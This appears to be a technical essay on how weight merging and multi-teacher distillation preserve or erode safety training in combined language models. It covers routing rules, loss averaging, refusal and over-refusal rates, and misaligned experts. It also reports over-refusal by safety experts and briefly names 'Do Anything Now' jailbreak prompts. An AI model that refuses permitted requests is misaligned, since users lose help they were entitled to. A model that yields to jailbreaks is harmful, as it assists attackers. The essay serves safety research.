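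If the score used to select experts ignores safety, the merge can leave out the safety expert entirely. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) tested a greedy method that adds experts one at a time and keeps each only if the merged model's validation score improves. Because that score measured accuracy, they suggest, the method may have excluded the safety expert whenever it hurt accuracy. Their results don't prove that this happened. Their largest greedy merge refused at most 23% of harmful requests, but a plain average that always included the safety expert refused only 25.5%.

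Choosing a mixture by its average score can also favor safety too heavily. On Llama, Jeong and colleagues' chosen mixture scored 31.8 on translation, while the best of the 36 test merges scored 49.7. It also refused 16.3% of harmless requests, the highest mean rate among the 11 methods they compared. Their safety score counted only refusals of harmful requests, so the selection rule did not penalize over-refusal.

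A minimum score has the same weakness if it covers only harmful requests, because a model can pass by refusing too much. It needs to be paired with a limit on over-refusal. Adding more minimums also makes false alarms more likely. If a good candidate has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent safety tests through noise, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. Integrators under a deadline may then treat failures as noise or lower the thresholds.

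Some changes to merge weights involve no trade-off. *Large-scale Model Merging via Recovery-aware Task Weighting* (2026) automates something close to Cohere's first tactic by giving more weight to tasks that the merged model has retained poorly. In 65 of 66 settings, its method improved both the mean accuracy and a score for the worst tasks. Those experiments used image-recognition models with 20 to 100 tasks, where one method can be better than another on every measure. Once an integrator has found the best mixtures available, further gains in one domain do reduce performance in another, and the size of the loss depends on the rule used to choose among those mixtures.

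The person who sets the merge weights may not have the most influence over them. Whoever chooses the metrics determines which losses are measured, and domains with more tests count for more in the average. Whoever sets a threshold can block a trade that the average would favour. Choosing the candidates for full evaluation is a less visible form of influence, because a mixture that nobody tests cannot be selected. At Cohere, one group or three could have made these decisions, and it is unclear from the company's report whether the safety team wrote the safety metrics.

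### Cheap corrections

Cohere points out that it could rebalance a merged model without further training, an option that a single training run doesn't give a safety team. If testers find late in the project that the model has become too willing to help with self-harm, the integrator can raise the safety expert's weight, average again and retest the same day or soon after. The safety team doesn't have to ask for another large training run, which a manager might refuse because of the cost or delay.

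Training one model on several rewards at once, instead of merging separate experts, can make its abilities hard to balance. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company T-Tech tried this with an 8-billion-parameter model. Instruction following improved from 0.731 to 0.801, but tool use in English fell from 61.2 to 54.5. Adding a third reward, for general answers, restored tool use but lowered instruction following to 0.687. The only competitive version needed 1.7 times the training budget, and each attempt at a better balance required another run. T-Tech trained separate experts and merged them instead. None of its experts was for safety, but a team balancing safety against other abilities would face the same problem.

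Integrators can also make narrower corrections. *SafeMERGE* (2025) repairs a fine-tuned model by blending in a safer one, but only in the layers where fine-tuning has moved the model away from safe behaviour. A threshold controls how many layers qualify. Raising it makes the model safer but somewhat worse at its task. Integrators can adjust this balance without retraining the model.

How much a safety team can gain by rebalancing the merge depends on how strongly the model responds to its weights. If large weight changes move performance in a domain by only 2–3%, as Cohere found, then an integrator who favours code can't harm safety much by changing the weights, and a safety team can't repair it much either. Closing a serious safety gap would still require a better safety expert. A code team that dislikes the safety team's correction can also ask for another rebalancing just as easily, so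 the outcome depends on who decides when to stop searching for new weights.

Timing limits the advantage further. Changing Command A's first set of weights late in the project would have required retraining the second-round experts. The second set was easy to change only until polishing began, because any later merge would have needed its own polishing.

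## What changes when experts are combined by distillation?

In weight merging, the integrator has one number per expert to debate. In distillation, the experts teach a student model, and the safety expert's influence depends on several settings: which prompts it supervises, how much its corrections count, and how the training program averages errors across short and long answers. Most of these settings look like routine engineering, and the people who choose them may not work on safety.

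### One training step

Suppose a prompt asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi network. One step of multi-teacher on-policy distillation goes as follows.

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The routing rule picks a teacher for the prompt, in this case the safety expert.
3. The teacher reads the prompt and the student's answer but writes nothing itself. At each position in the answer, it gives a probability for every token that could come next.
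4. The training program compares these probabilities with the student's own and adjusts the student's parameters to bring the two closer.

"On-policy" means that the student learns from its own answers. A student that only imitates text written by experts gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes. If the student starts answering a harmful request with "Sure, first you need", the safety expert still scores everything that follows, and a well-trained expert will give higher scores to words that break off the answer. Reflection prepared its expert for this with conversations in which earlier turns contained harmful material and only the last turn was a safe recovery.

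The comparison in the fourth step uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a student with probabilities p and a teacher with probabilities q, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) ),

summed over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree and grows when the student favours tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. Imagine that an answer can only open with "Sure" or "No". If the student gives these 90% and 10%, and the safety expert gives them 5% and 95%, the divergence is

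0.9 · ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.95) ≈ 2.4,

which is a strong correction. A teacher that also gave 90% and 10% would produce a divergence of zero, and the student would learn nothing from it. Engineers call this version the reverse KL divergence because the student's probabilities come first and do the weighting.

For V4, DeepSeek minimised a weighted sum of these divergences, one for each expert:

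L = w₁ · D(student‖expert₁) + … + wₙ · D(student‖expertₙ).

It says each weight is "typically determined by the relative importance of the expert", but doesn't give the weights or say who judges importance. If V4 had a safety expert, somebody at the company decided how important it was compared with the code expert.

The formula looks like the one for merge weights, but in distillation, matching one expert more closely need not make the student match another less closely. A student can in principle match two teachers perfectly if they supervise different prompts. In Reflection's comparison of Beam with its two teachers, Beam, the student, scored higher than the better-scoring teacher on 11 of 15 tests of coding, mathematics, tool use and general ability. None of the 15 tests measured refusals.

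Developers also differ in how many of the teacher's probabilities they use. DeepSeek compares probabilities for the whole vocabulary, because scoring only the token that the student wrote, which takes less compute, made training unstable. IQuest Research's *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for coding agents, describes single-token scoring with a cap on the size of each correction. The difference could affect refusals. When the student writes "Sure" where the teacher would probably refuse, single-token scoring shows only that "Sure" was a poor choice, while the full comparison also shows which tokens the teacher rates as more likely.

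### What the mixed RL stage did

DeepSeek replaced V3.2's mixed RL stage with distillation and kept RL only for training the separate experts. For tasks without a checkable answer, the model being trained also acted as the judge, guided by written rubrics.

Switching to distillation removed the stage in which one model earned rewards in every domain. In a mixed run, a judge scores complete answers from the model that the company intends to release. In distillation, training measures only how closely the student matches its teachers, and V4's formula includes no separate reward for a good answer. If the safety expert refuses too often, the student learns to do the same.

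Upstage defends this arrangement in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*. It considers a further reward largely redundant because the experts had already trained on rewards, and without one the student has no scoring system to game. Upstage accepts that this gives up the chance for the student to surpass its teachers. The arrangement gives the safety team some protection, since its expert's behaviour is the explicit target on safety prompts. But a late change to the refusal policy takes more work, because the developer has to retrain the expert and distil again.

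### Who teaches safety?

The published pipelines give safety very different places among the teachers.

| Model | Teachers | Safety among the teachers | How a prompt gets its teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten | Not among the four domains given as examples | By relevance to the task |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve | Separate experts for safety and for abstention | Exactly one teacher per prompt |
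| Beam | Two | Part of a broad alignment expert | By type of task, with some types shared at random |
| IQuest-Q1 | Four | All four described as agentic | By domain of the task |

DeepSeek's examples of its domains are mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. One of the unnamed teachers may have taught refusals, but the total number of teachers doesn't show whether one did. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, and V4 has three levels, so four domains at three levels each would already make twelve teachers. Safety could also have entered through the rubrics for another expert, such as the one for instruction following.

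Solar Open 2 has the clearest division of labour. Like Xiaomi's earlier MiMo-V2-Flash, it had a separate safety teacher. This teacher is one of a family of four experts, and the others cover instruction following, human preference and abstention, which usually means declining to answer when the model doesn't know. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes a specialist as "neither balanced nor deployable alone". An overcautious safety expert is therefore less of a problem than it would be as a finished product, provided that it supervises only safety prompts and that these include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

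Beam's alignment expert covers far more than safety. Reflection ranked the principles it should follow, putting safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant first, without exception, then accuracy and instruction following, then helpfulness. The people who train this expert therefore settle most conflicts between safety and helpfulness before the integrator receives it. They gave safety a fixed 5% of the expert's RL data, with five harmful requests for every harmless one.

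That RL stage made the expert more cautious. Compared with the SFT model, its refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, and its answers to harmless requests fell by 10.5%. Distillation then reversed much of both changes, cutting refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raising answers to harmless ones by 9.9%. Reflection saw the same pattern throughout its training iterations. The student answered only slightly fewer harmless requests than the SFT model, but it kept less than half of the gain in refusals of harmful ones.

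Reflection's figures don't distinguish between two explanations for this pattern. The agentic teacher may have caused it, because although it supervised none of the safety prompts, it acted on the same parameters. A simpler possibility is that the student had only partly caught up with the expert, since it started from its own round of SFT, without the expert's RL training.

IQuest Research's four experts cover user experience in the terminal, work across different agent programs, long tasks, and general agent work that includes conversation. It labels none of them a safety expert. Refusals might come from the SFT data or from examples given to any of the four. The expert for long tasks also covers cybersecurity, where the same technique can be used for defence or attack. IQuest-Q1 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of reproducing real software vulnerabilities, and helped human specialists write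 30 vulnerability reports in three days. Whoever trained that expert influenced which security requests the student model will help with, even if nobody thought of this as safety work.

### Routing a harmful request

Suppose a user requests a script that copies the passwords saved in a browser and uploads them to a server. If the prompt is in the coding data, the code expert supervises the student's answer. If that expert learned from software tasks and would open with "Sure" 90% of the time, just like the student, the divergence is zero and the student keeps opening with "Sure" as often as before. With the safety expert as teacher, the same answer would receive the strong correction calculated earlier. The label on the prompt can therefore change what the student learns even when both experts stay the same.

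Reflection publishes its routing rule for Beam, which works by type of task.

| Type of task | Agentic expert | Alignment expert |
|---|---|---|
| Code, software engineering and terminal tasks | 100% | 0% |
| Mathematics, science and search | 100% | 0% |
| General tool use, mixed datasets | 60% | 40% |
| Instruction following | 50% | 50% |
| Questions on supplied documents and long inputs | 50% | 50% |
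| Conversation, knowledge calibration, identity and safety | 0% | 100% |

A harmful coding request therefore reaches the alignment expert only if someone has classified it as a safety task. When Reflection trained that expert, it classified some agent tasks this way, including dangerous tool calls and attempts to plant malicious instructions in what an agent reads. If the distillation data had the same mix, the alignment expert would have evaluated those tasks during distillation too.

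Overtly harmful requests are probably rare in ordinary coding data, much of which developers build from public software projects. The greater risk may be that the student, trained on many coding prompts where full cooperation is right, learns to cooperate with anything that resembles a coding task. To prevent this, the safety team must write harmful prompts that look like coding work and make sure the routing rule identifies them. An integrator who sorts prompts by subject could undo this work by sending those prompts to the coding expert, even without reading any of the answers.

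Sharing prompts between teachers only partly solves the problem. Take a harmful request in a category that Beam splits evenly, and suppose the agentic expert opens with "Sure" 90% of the time and the alignment expert 5% of the time. The student that minimises the average divergence has probabilities proportional to

q₁^½ · q₂^½,

the geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities. It would open with "Sure" about 41% of the time. With the 60:40 split for tool use, the figure rises to about 54%. These teacher probabilities are invented, but the formula follows from the loss function. A student with two teachers who disagree about a dangerous request ends up with a compromise, and the routing percentages decide which side it favours.

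Reflection looked for a related fault that it calls "split-braining", in which the student behaves like one teacher or the other depending on the kind of prompt it detects. It put hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and found no significant loss of reasoning ability. It also found that models sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved as the alignment expert had taught. Reflection interpreted this as a sign that some features tied to the agentic expert's prompts were deeply ingrained. The reasoning test did not cover the reverse case, a harmful request in an agentic setting, which is more worrying for safety.

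### How averaging changes safety's share

After routing, the training program has to combine the divergences from every token of every answer into one number. A simple average over all the tokens gives a refusal less weight than an agent run, because refusals are short and agent runs are long.

In an invented example, a batch of 100 prompts has 5 safety prompts with 300-token answers and 95 agent tasks with 20,000-token answers. Safety supplies 5% of the answers but only 1,500 of the 1,901,500 tokens, or about 0.08%. With one safety teacher and one agent teacher, safety's weight in the loss depends on the rule as follows.

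| Averaging rule | Safety's weight | Who uses the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Over all tokens in the batch | 0.08% | Reflection, for Beam |
| Within each answer, then over answers | 5% | IQuest Research, for IQuest-Q1 |
| Within each teacher's answers, then over teachers | 50% | Liang and colleagues, in experiments without a safety expert |

An engineer could move from the first row to the second by changing one line of code, which would raise safety's weight more than sixtyfold. Adding safety prompts is a much clumsier way to raise it. Under the first rule, about 78 of the 100 prompts would have to be safety prompts for safety to make up 5% of the tokens.

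Safety's share of answers can be much larger than its share of tokens. In the SFT data for Beam's alignment expert, safety made up 1.62% of the examples but only 0.18% of the tokens, according to Reflection. Those figures cover only the expert's training, and the published routing percentages don't show how many safety prompts the student saw during distillation. Upstage, whose student learns from a safety expert and five agent experts, doesn't say how it averages across answers.

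A tiny weight for the safety expert may still be enough if its corrections are large. The first few words of a response often determine whether a model refuses, and the student's predictions there can differ sharply from the safety expert's. On most tokens in a long agent run, the predictions of the student and all the experts may already match. Token counts alone therefore understate safety's influence somewhat.

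Averaging by answer still does little for safety within long runs. If an agent issues one dangerous 50-token command during a 20,000-token run, that command carries 0.25% of the run's weight. A team that checked only safety's share of answers would miss this, because the run counts as agent work.

### Imbalance between teachers

Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of imbalance in *Open-MOPD*. They trained experts in mathematics, code and instruction following from one 3-billion-parameter model, then distilled them into a single student. Instruction following supplied 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens that trained the student. Answers to those prompts averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 for the other two domains. Routing errors could not explain the result, because every prompt went to the correct teacher.

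The researchers distilled each expert into a separate model as a benchmark for the combined student. The student scored 6.16 points lower than this benchmark on instruction following and 1.89 points lower on mathematics. Overall, it achieved 35.6% of the improvement that separate RL experts had made over the starting model. Across the three domains, the student averaged 28.05 points, compared with 28.96 for a mixed RL run and 30.46 for one form of weight merging. Distillation with poor settings can therefore perform worse than the methods it replaces.

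Gao and colleagues made three corrections. They first reweighted the tokens so that each domain had a third of the total weight, so a token of instruction following counted almost 50 times as much as a token of code. This raised the average by 1.17 points, nearly all of it from instruction following. They then set each domain's share according to the remaining gap between student and teacher, which added another 0.72 points. Third, when the student made several updates from one batch of answers, they recalculated its probabilities before each update instead of using old ones, which added 0.81 points.

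With these changes, the recovered improvement rose from 35.6% to 83.4%, but part of that increase came from using larger batches of answers and several updates per batch in the final version. Plain distillation with the same batches and updates scored 29.28, which works out to a recovery of about 54%. The fairer comparison is therefore between 54% and 83%, which is still a large gain.

The second correction has a drawback for safety. As the student came closer to the instruction-following expert, that domain's share of the weight fell from 34.5% to 17.1%. A safety domain could lose weight in the same way once the student matched the safety expert on most tokens, even if it still failed on a few unusual attacks. Reversing the rule is not a solution, because training collapsed at step 74 when the researchers gave more weight to domains with smaller gaps.

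Token counts don't explain every failure. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, plain distillation averaged the loss over all tokens, and agentic business tasks had most of them, with answers about five times as long as those on visual perception. Yet the agentic score fell from 72.90 to 69.26, while the perception score made up 59% of the difference between the starting model and the perception expert. The experts had moved far from the common starting model, and before distillation the agentic expert's likely next tokens matched the student's less often than the perception expert's did.

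Liang and colleagues attribute such failures to the student's starting point, the choice of prompts, the averaging rule, and the lack of anything to preserve existing abilities. Their recipe changes all four, so its 97.0% recovery doesn't measure the effect of averaging alone. To preserve abilities, they add a frozen copy of the student's starting point as an extra teacher with the same weight as each expert. A developer without a safety expert could use such a copy to preserve the starting model's refusals. This would only work if the prompts for that teacher included harmful requests, and Liang and colleagues drew theirs from their experts' six domains.

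### When teachers disagree

Gao and colleagues found little support for another possible explanation, that the teachers pull the student's parameters in opposite directions. When all three teachers scored the same answers, the highest and lowest probabilities they gave a token differed by a factor of more than about 2.7 on only 0.62% of tokens. Leaving out the tokens on which the teachers disagreed most lowered the average score by 0.52 to 0.75 points.

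*Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion with a medical expert. Its 4-billion-parameter student averaged 41.01% on medical tests before distillation and 47.90% after learning from the medical teacher alone. When the student also learned from a mathematics teacher, its medical score ended at 39.45%, and with a code teacher instead, it ended at 40.75%. Both scores were lower than before distillation, although every medical prompt had gone to the medical teacher. Combining mathematics and code caused no such problem.

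The difference may come from the teachers. Gao and colleagues used RL to train all their teachers from the student's starting model, whereas Tian and colleagues used a medical model from another developer that was twice the student's size. A safety expert in an expert-then-merge pipeline usually shares a starting model with the other experts, so it should resemble Gao and colleagues' teachers. But it is meant to respond differently from the other experts to harmful requests. If such requests are rare, the average difference between the teachers' outputs across all tokens will look small even when their responses to those requests are completely different.

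Tian and colleagues' remedy, cross-teacher guarding, has a second teacher score the answers that routing assigned to the first. Training compares both teachers with a frozen reference model. It strengthens the first teacher's correction where both differ from the reference in the same direction, and weakens it where they differ in opposite directions. It also removes part of any parameter update that would move the student away from the second teacher, but keeps a minimum amount so that the student still learns from the first. Medical accuracy rose to 48.23% when medicine was paired with mathematics and to 47.75% when it was paired with code. Across both pairs and two sizes of student, guarding beat plain distillation on medicine by 5.6 to 8.8 points.

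Balancing token shares did not fix the same problem. When Tian and colleagues combined all three domains, plain distillation scored 41.03% on medicine, Gao and colleagues' method scored 38.83%, and guarding scored 48.45%. The right correction seems to depend on whether a domain has too little training signal or conflicts with another domain, so an integrator has to measure both.

Neither study tested a safety expert, but guarding might help with the password-stealing script. A safety expert could act as the second teacher and score answers to coding prompts. On that request, it would oppose the code expert's push towards "Sure", so the student would learn less compliance from the example. The student would not learn to refuse, because the second teacher can only weaken corrections, not add its own. An overcautious safety expert would also weaken useful lessons from harmless security tasks.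 The code team would then have good reason to object, and the integrator would have to decide how strong the guard should be.

### Correcting a distilled model

After distillation, the safety team can no longer correct the model by averaging the experts again with new merge weights, the correction that takes the least compute. Changing the routing rule or a loss weight has no effect until the student trains again. For Beam, each step of that training used 4,096 answers, and Reflection allowed up to 256,000 tokens of context.

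A correction may not require repeating the whole run. Liang and colleagues' repair stage took only 10 updates, after 164 for the main distillation. It had a head start because it began by averaging the student's parameters with those of the experts whose abilities had lagged behind. IQuest Research uses merging more extensively, at several points in its pipeline, and eventually merges both the experts and the distilled student. Its report describes the weights for these merges only as "prescribed".

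## Does safety training survive the merge?

Published experiments suggest that a safety team's work can't end when it hands over its expert. Merged and distilled models usually keep some of the expert's behaviour, but the amount ranges from nearly all to almost none, and much of the variation comes from choices the integrator makes.

The answer also depends on what the merged model is compared with. Researchers evaluating merging as a method compare the merged model with one trained on a mixture of safety and general data. A safety team has more reason to compare it with the safety expert. The merged model can be safer than the model trained on mixed data but still less safe than the safety expert.

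### Merging compared with mixing data

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, ran an experiment that allows both comparisons. They worked at Cohere and its research lab, and published the year before Command A came out. They started from Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model that Cohere had not optimised for safety. They trained one copy on general data, one on safety data and one on a mixture with 15% safety data, then merged the first two copies in four ways:

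- Linear merging averages the parameters.
- SLERP blends two models along a curve instead of a straight line.
- TIES discards each expert's small parameter changes. Where experts push a parameter in opposite directions, it keeps only the changes in the dominant direction.
- DARE-TIES drops some changes at random, then applies TIES.

The team did this once with SFT models and again with models that had also been preference-tuned. The team used GPT-4 to measure how often each model gave harmful answers in six languages, and how often its general answers beat Aya 23's. All figures are percentages, and reductions in harmful answers are relative to Aya 23.

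| Model | Fall in harmful answers, SFT | Win rate, SFT | Fall in harmful answers, preference tuning | Win rate, preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 41.4 | 70.0 | 39.2 | 70.7 |
| Safety data only | 64.4 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Mixture, 15% safety | 56.6 | 67.4 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| Linear merge | 49.1 | 76.0 | 48.6 | 75.0 |
| SLERP merge | 58.2 | 72.6 | 57.8 | 78.0 |
| TIES merge | 45.2 | 74.9 | 65.1 | 63.6 |
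| DARE-TIES merge | 56.1 | 70.0 | 55.9 | 78.5 |

SLERP beat the mixture on both measures in both rounds. After SFT, the other three methods all produced a less safe model than the mixture did. After preference tuning, TIES produced the safest merge, but its win rate was 7.4 points below the mixture's.

None of the eight merges was as safe as the safety-only model from the same round. If the gap between the general-only and safety-only models measures the effect of safety training, SLERP kept 73% of that effect after SFT and 64% after preference tuning. Linear merging kept about a third both times, while TIES kept 17% and then 89%. The mixture kept 66% and 53%, so a developer who uses it instead of merging also loses some of the effect.

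Aakanksha and colleagues also compared tuning before and after a SLERP merge. Tuning the experts and then merging them cut harmful answers by 57.8%, with a win rate of 78.0%. Merging first and then tuning the result cut harmful answers by 61.2%, but the win rate was 74.0%. The larger cut in harmful answers favours having a safety team keep working after the merge. It also fits Cohere's later statement that polishing did the most for Command A's ability to respond safely and helpfully.

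In a second paper with the main title *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view of merging. They compared 12 merging methods with three ways of mixing data, looking for a balance of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and found merging better overall. Their own merging method gained 2–5% over data mixing and 1–3% over earlier merging methods. Those gains are for the three qualities together, so they don't show how much harmlessness improved.

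*MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) was less favourable to merging. The team trained experts in instruction following, mathematics, languages, code and safety from Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and tried eight merging methods. When the tasks were balanced and didn't conflict, a single model trained on all of them did better on them than the merged models. Safety may be an exception, because training a model to refuse can conflict with training it to help.

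### Merging five experts

*Learning Not to Interfere* (Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for safety. Every ordinary merge of the MergeBench experts scored higher than the safety expert on XSTest. On Llama 8B, the safety expert scored 84.6 and the five merges scored between 89.7 and 93.7. On Gemma 9B, the expert scored 83.1 and the merges scored between 92.6 and 94.6.

This doesn't mean the merged models refused more harmful requests. MergeBench scores XSTest by accuracy, and the full test includes both unsafe requests and harmless ones that resemble them. A safety expert that refuses too often loses points on the harmless requests. Merging it with four experts that mostly learned to help could correct the over-refusal and raise the total score, even if the merged model complied with a few more harmful requests. Ramesh and colleagues don't report the two kinds of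 error separately, but they show a case where merging removed an appropriate refusal.

Choudhary and colleagues merged two Gemma safety models, one for refusing attacks and one for grading harm. The refusal expert alone refused 88.0% of adversarial requests and answered 73.8% of harmless ones. After linear merging, the refusal rate for adversarial requests fell to 81.1%, and the answer rate for harmless ones rose to 81.0%. Whether this change counts as damage depends on the refusal policy and on whether the safety team had already set the balance it wanted between refusing attacks and answering harmless requests.

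Kozodoi and colleagues found much lower refusal rates when they merged five Qwen experts, one of them for safety. They also varied how long they trained the experts. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from the HarmBench test that the merged 4-billion-parameter model refused. "Optimum" means the point in training when each expert's error on held-out data was lowest.

| Merging method | Experts trained to the optimum | Three times as long | Five times as long |
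|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 25.5 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 42.0 | 50.0 | 44.0 |
| TIES | 53.5 | 68.5 | 64.0 |
| DARE-TIES | 53.5 | 60.0 | 61.5 |

An integrator merging the experts in the last column could produce a model that refuses 6% of harmful requests or one that refuses 64%, even if the safety team changed nothing. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that refusal training changes a small, distinct set of parameters. TIES keeps those changes and discards noise from the other experts, whereas averaging dilutes all the changes.

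The same study also has weaknesses as evidence that merging loses safety training. It gives no refusal rate for the safety expert before merging, so the size of any drop is unknown. It doesn't measure over-refusal either. The researchers trained small add-on sets of parameters instead of the whole model, and large developers may not train their experts that way.

### An expert that rarely refuses

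Merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety, according to Choudhary and colleagues' summary of Hammoud and colleagues (2024), a paper subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch". Even an excellent safety expert may therefore not keep the merged model safe. This matters to any lab whose code or agent team trains without safety data, because such training can weaken refusals that the starting model already had.

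Later results suggest that one unsafe model doesn't always make the merged model unsafe. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, the harm-grading model refused only 0.8% of adversarial requests, compared with 28.7% for the starting model. When it was merged with the refusal expert, the merged model still refused more than 81% under all four methods. But the refusal expert had a large advantage, because it had trained on about 262,000 examples and the harm-grading model on about 9,000.

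The researchers then retrained the refusal expert on 9,000 examples, after which it refused 77.0% of attacks on its own. The rate fell to 58.8% with both linear merging and SLERP, and to 69.2% with TIES. DARE-TIES, which had kept the most refusals in the first experiment, cut it to 29.2%, almost exactly the starting model's rate. Testing the expert alone would have given a safety team little warning of this drop.

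This is an imperfect test of Hammoud and colleagues' claim. The grading model had learned to reply to a request with a harm rating, so it could fail to refuse without helping the attacker. The test does show that the outcome depends on how far the other experts have moved the parameters, which the safety team doesn't control.

Distillation may give more protection against a bad expert. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) describes an experiment with a Llama 2 7B model that harmful training had made misaligned while it learned to write database queries. The misaligned model was the teacher for queries, and the original model was the teacher for safety. Harmful requests succeeded 20.1% of the time in one test setting and 2.4% in another. With a clean query teacher, the rates were 25.3% and 2.4%, and with no query teacher they were 23.0% and 1.9%. The misaligned teacher did no visible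 harm because the safety teacher supervised the harmful prompts. This protection depends on the routing rule recognising such prompts.

### Safety after distillation

Beam offers the most direct evidence from a large release. Reflection reports that the released model refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged over harm categories and conversation turns. Combining these figures with the relative changes Reflection reports for each stage gives rough scores for the earlier models.

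| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | about 86% | about 83% |
| Alignment expert, after RL | about 93% | about 74% |
| Beam, after distillation | 88.9% | 81.5% |

These estimates assume that Reflection used the same version of the test at every stage. If so, the share of harmful requests answered rose from about 7% in the expert to 11% in Beam, while the share of harmless requests that went unanswered fell from about 26% to 18.5%. Reflection may well have preferred Beam's balance. But a safety team that approved the expert would have approved a noticeably different model from the one users received.

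The form of distillation matters too. Beam's training compares the student with its teacher one token at a time, whereas sequence-level distillation scores the whole answer at once. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) shows that sequence-level distillation rewards the student for choosing openings after which it and the teacher agree, even if the teacher would rarely choose those openings. The start of a refusal is plausibly one such opening, because the rest of a refusal is fairly predictable.

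In one experiment, a teacher with 8 billion parameters refused 17.5% of harmless requests. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained at sequence level refused nearly all of them, but students trained token by token did not have this problem.

Token-by-token training has a different weakness when it uses the reverse KL divergence, as Beam's did. It multiplies the correction for each token by the probability that the student already gives that token. Suppose again that an answer can open only with "Sure" or "No", and that the safety expert chooses "No" 95% of the time. Strauss and colleagues' formula then gives these strengths for the push towards "No":

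| Student's probability of "No" | Reverse KL (student's probabilities first) | Forward KL (teacher's probabilities first) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.95 |

Reverse KL gives by far the weaker push to the student that almost never refuses, although that student has more to learn. Strauss and colleagues saw this effect when they taught a student to use programming interfaces released after the student was. The student learned to use them with forward KL but had trouble with reverse KL. They didn't test whether the same happens with refusals. Reflection reduced the risk by including the alignment expert's safety data in the SFT of its student, Beam, so Beam refused many harmful requests before distillation began.

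The teacher's over-refusal rate also doesn't reliably predict the student's. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a localised form of distillation with a teacher that refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. For all four starting models, the students learned safety from this teacher without becoming overcautious. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) combined a well-calibrated safety teacher with the original model, but the student didn't fully inherit the teacher's safety or the original model's expressiveness. It did worse than a student with the safety teacher alone.

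Training a model on text written by a safety expert may work less well than training it on the expert's live corrections. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) transferred safety between two 1.7-billion-parameter models and found that students learned more from corrections to their own answers than from the teacher's answers. Students trained on the teacher's answers could be less resistant to attacks than a model with ordinary safety post-training.

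### Requests unlike the training prompts

A student can match its teachers on the prompts used for distillation and still behave differently elsewhere. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3 models in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. The students reached 96–103% of their teachers' scores on mathematics similar to the training problems, but scored 2–16% below the model they had started from on harder competition problems.

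Weak teachers explain only part of this. A student taught by a 32-billion-parameter model that was generally better than it still lost about three points on the harder problems. Older methods did no better. When the researchers combined two or three sets of mathematics problems, distilled students fell an average of 11.2 points below their starting model on the harder problems, compared with 15.7 points for mixed RL.

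Combining skills was difficult too. One student learned coding from one teacher and how to handle long inputs from another. It improved on tests of each skill, but on coding tasks with long inputs it scored about the same as before training and below both teachers. Across three such pairs of skills, students scored 18–24% below the best teacher on tasks that needed both.

Wang and colleagues did not test safety, but refusing a dangerous step in the middle of a long coding job also combines skills that different experts teach. A student might refuse harmful requests in conversation as reliably as the safety expert but fail to refuse them during an agent task. Testing the student on the safety expert's own prompts wouldn't reveal this failure.

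In mathematics, better teachers and broader training data together removed the losses. Training that also preserved the starting model's behaviour on extra prompts improved results on five of eight tests outside the training range, but slightly worsened results within it. A safety team could do the equivalent by adding harmful requests to long inputs, code and agent tasks before distillation, which would need the cooperation of the teams that own those tasks.

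### From small models to large releases

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and size seems to matter. Merging works better with stronger starting models, according to He and colleagues. In *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (2026), four standard merging methods averaged 42–45% on a set of safety tests with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and 74–80% with an 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model had also received instruction training, so size may not be the main reason for its higher scores.

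Model size can also change the balance between the two kinds of error. When Reflection enlarged an early alignment expert from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and recipe, over-refusals fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while the expert's success on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. Large developers might lose less in a merge than academic experiments suggest, but those experiments can't be used to estimate the loss for a model a hundred times bigger.

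Counting refusals leaves out much of what a safety policy covers. Three of the four safety tests in MergeBench measure only how often a model refuses. In Choudhary and colleagues' first experiment, the merged models kept most of their refusals but largely lost the ability to grade harm. Cohere's policy for Command A depends on finer distinctions, such as the one between educational material about self-harm, which is allowed, and encouragement, which is not. A merge could damage a model's ability to make such distinctions and leave its refusal rate almost unchanged.

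An average score can also rise while the safety score falls. Ramesh and colleagues' method for adapting experts before merging raised the average across five domains in all ten of their comparisons, but the safety score fell in five of the ten. Even an average of safety scores can rise while the score on one type of prompt falls. The method in *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* raised the safety average in all seven merges of the 3-billion-parameter model, but in six of them the score fell on "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell a model to act as if it had no rules.

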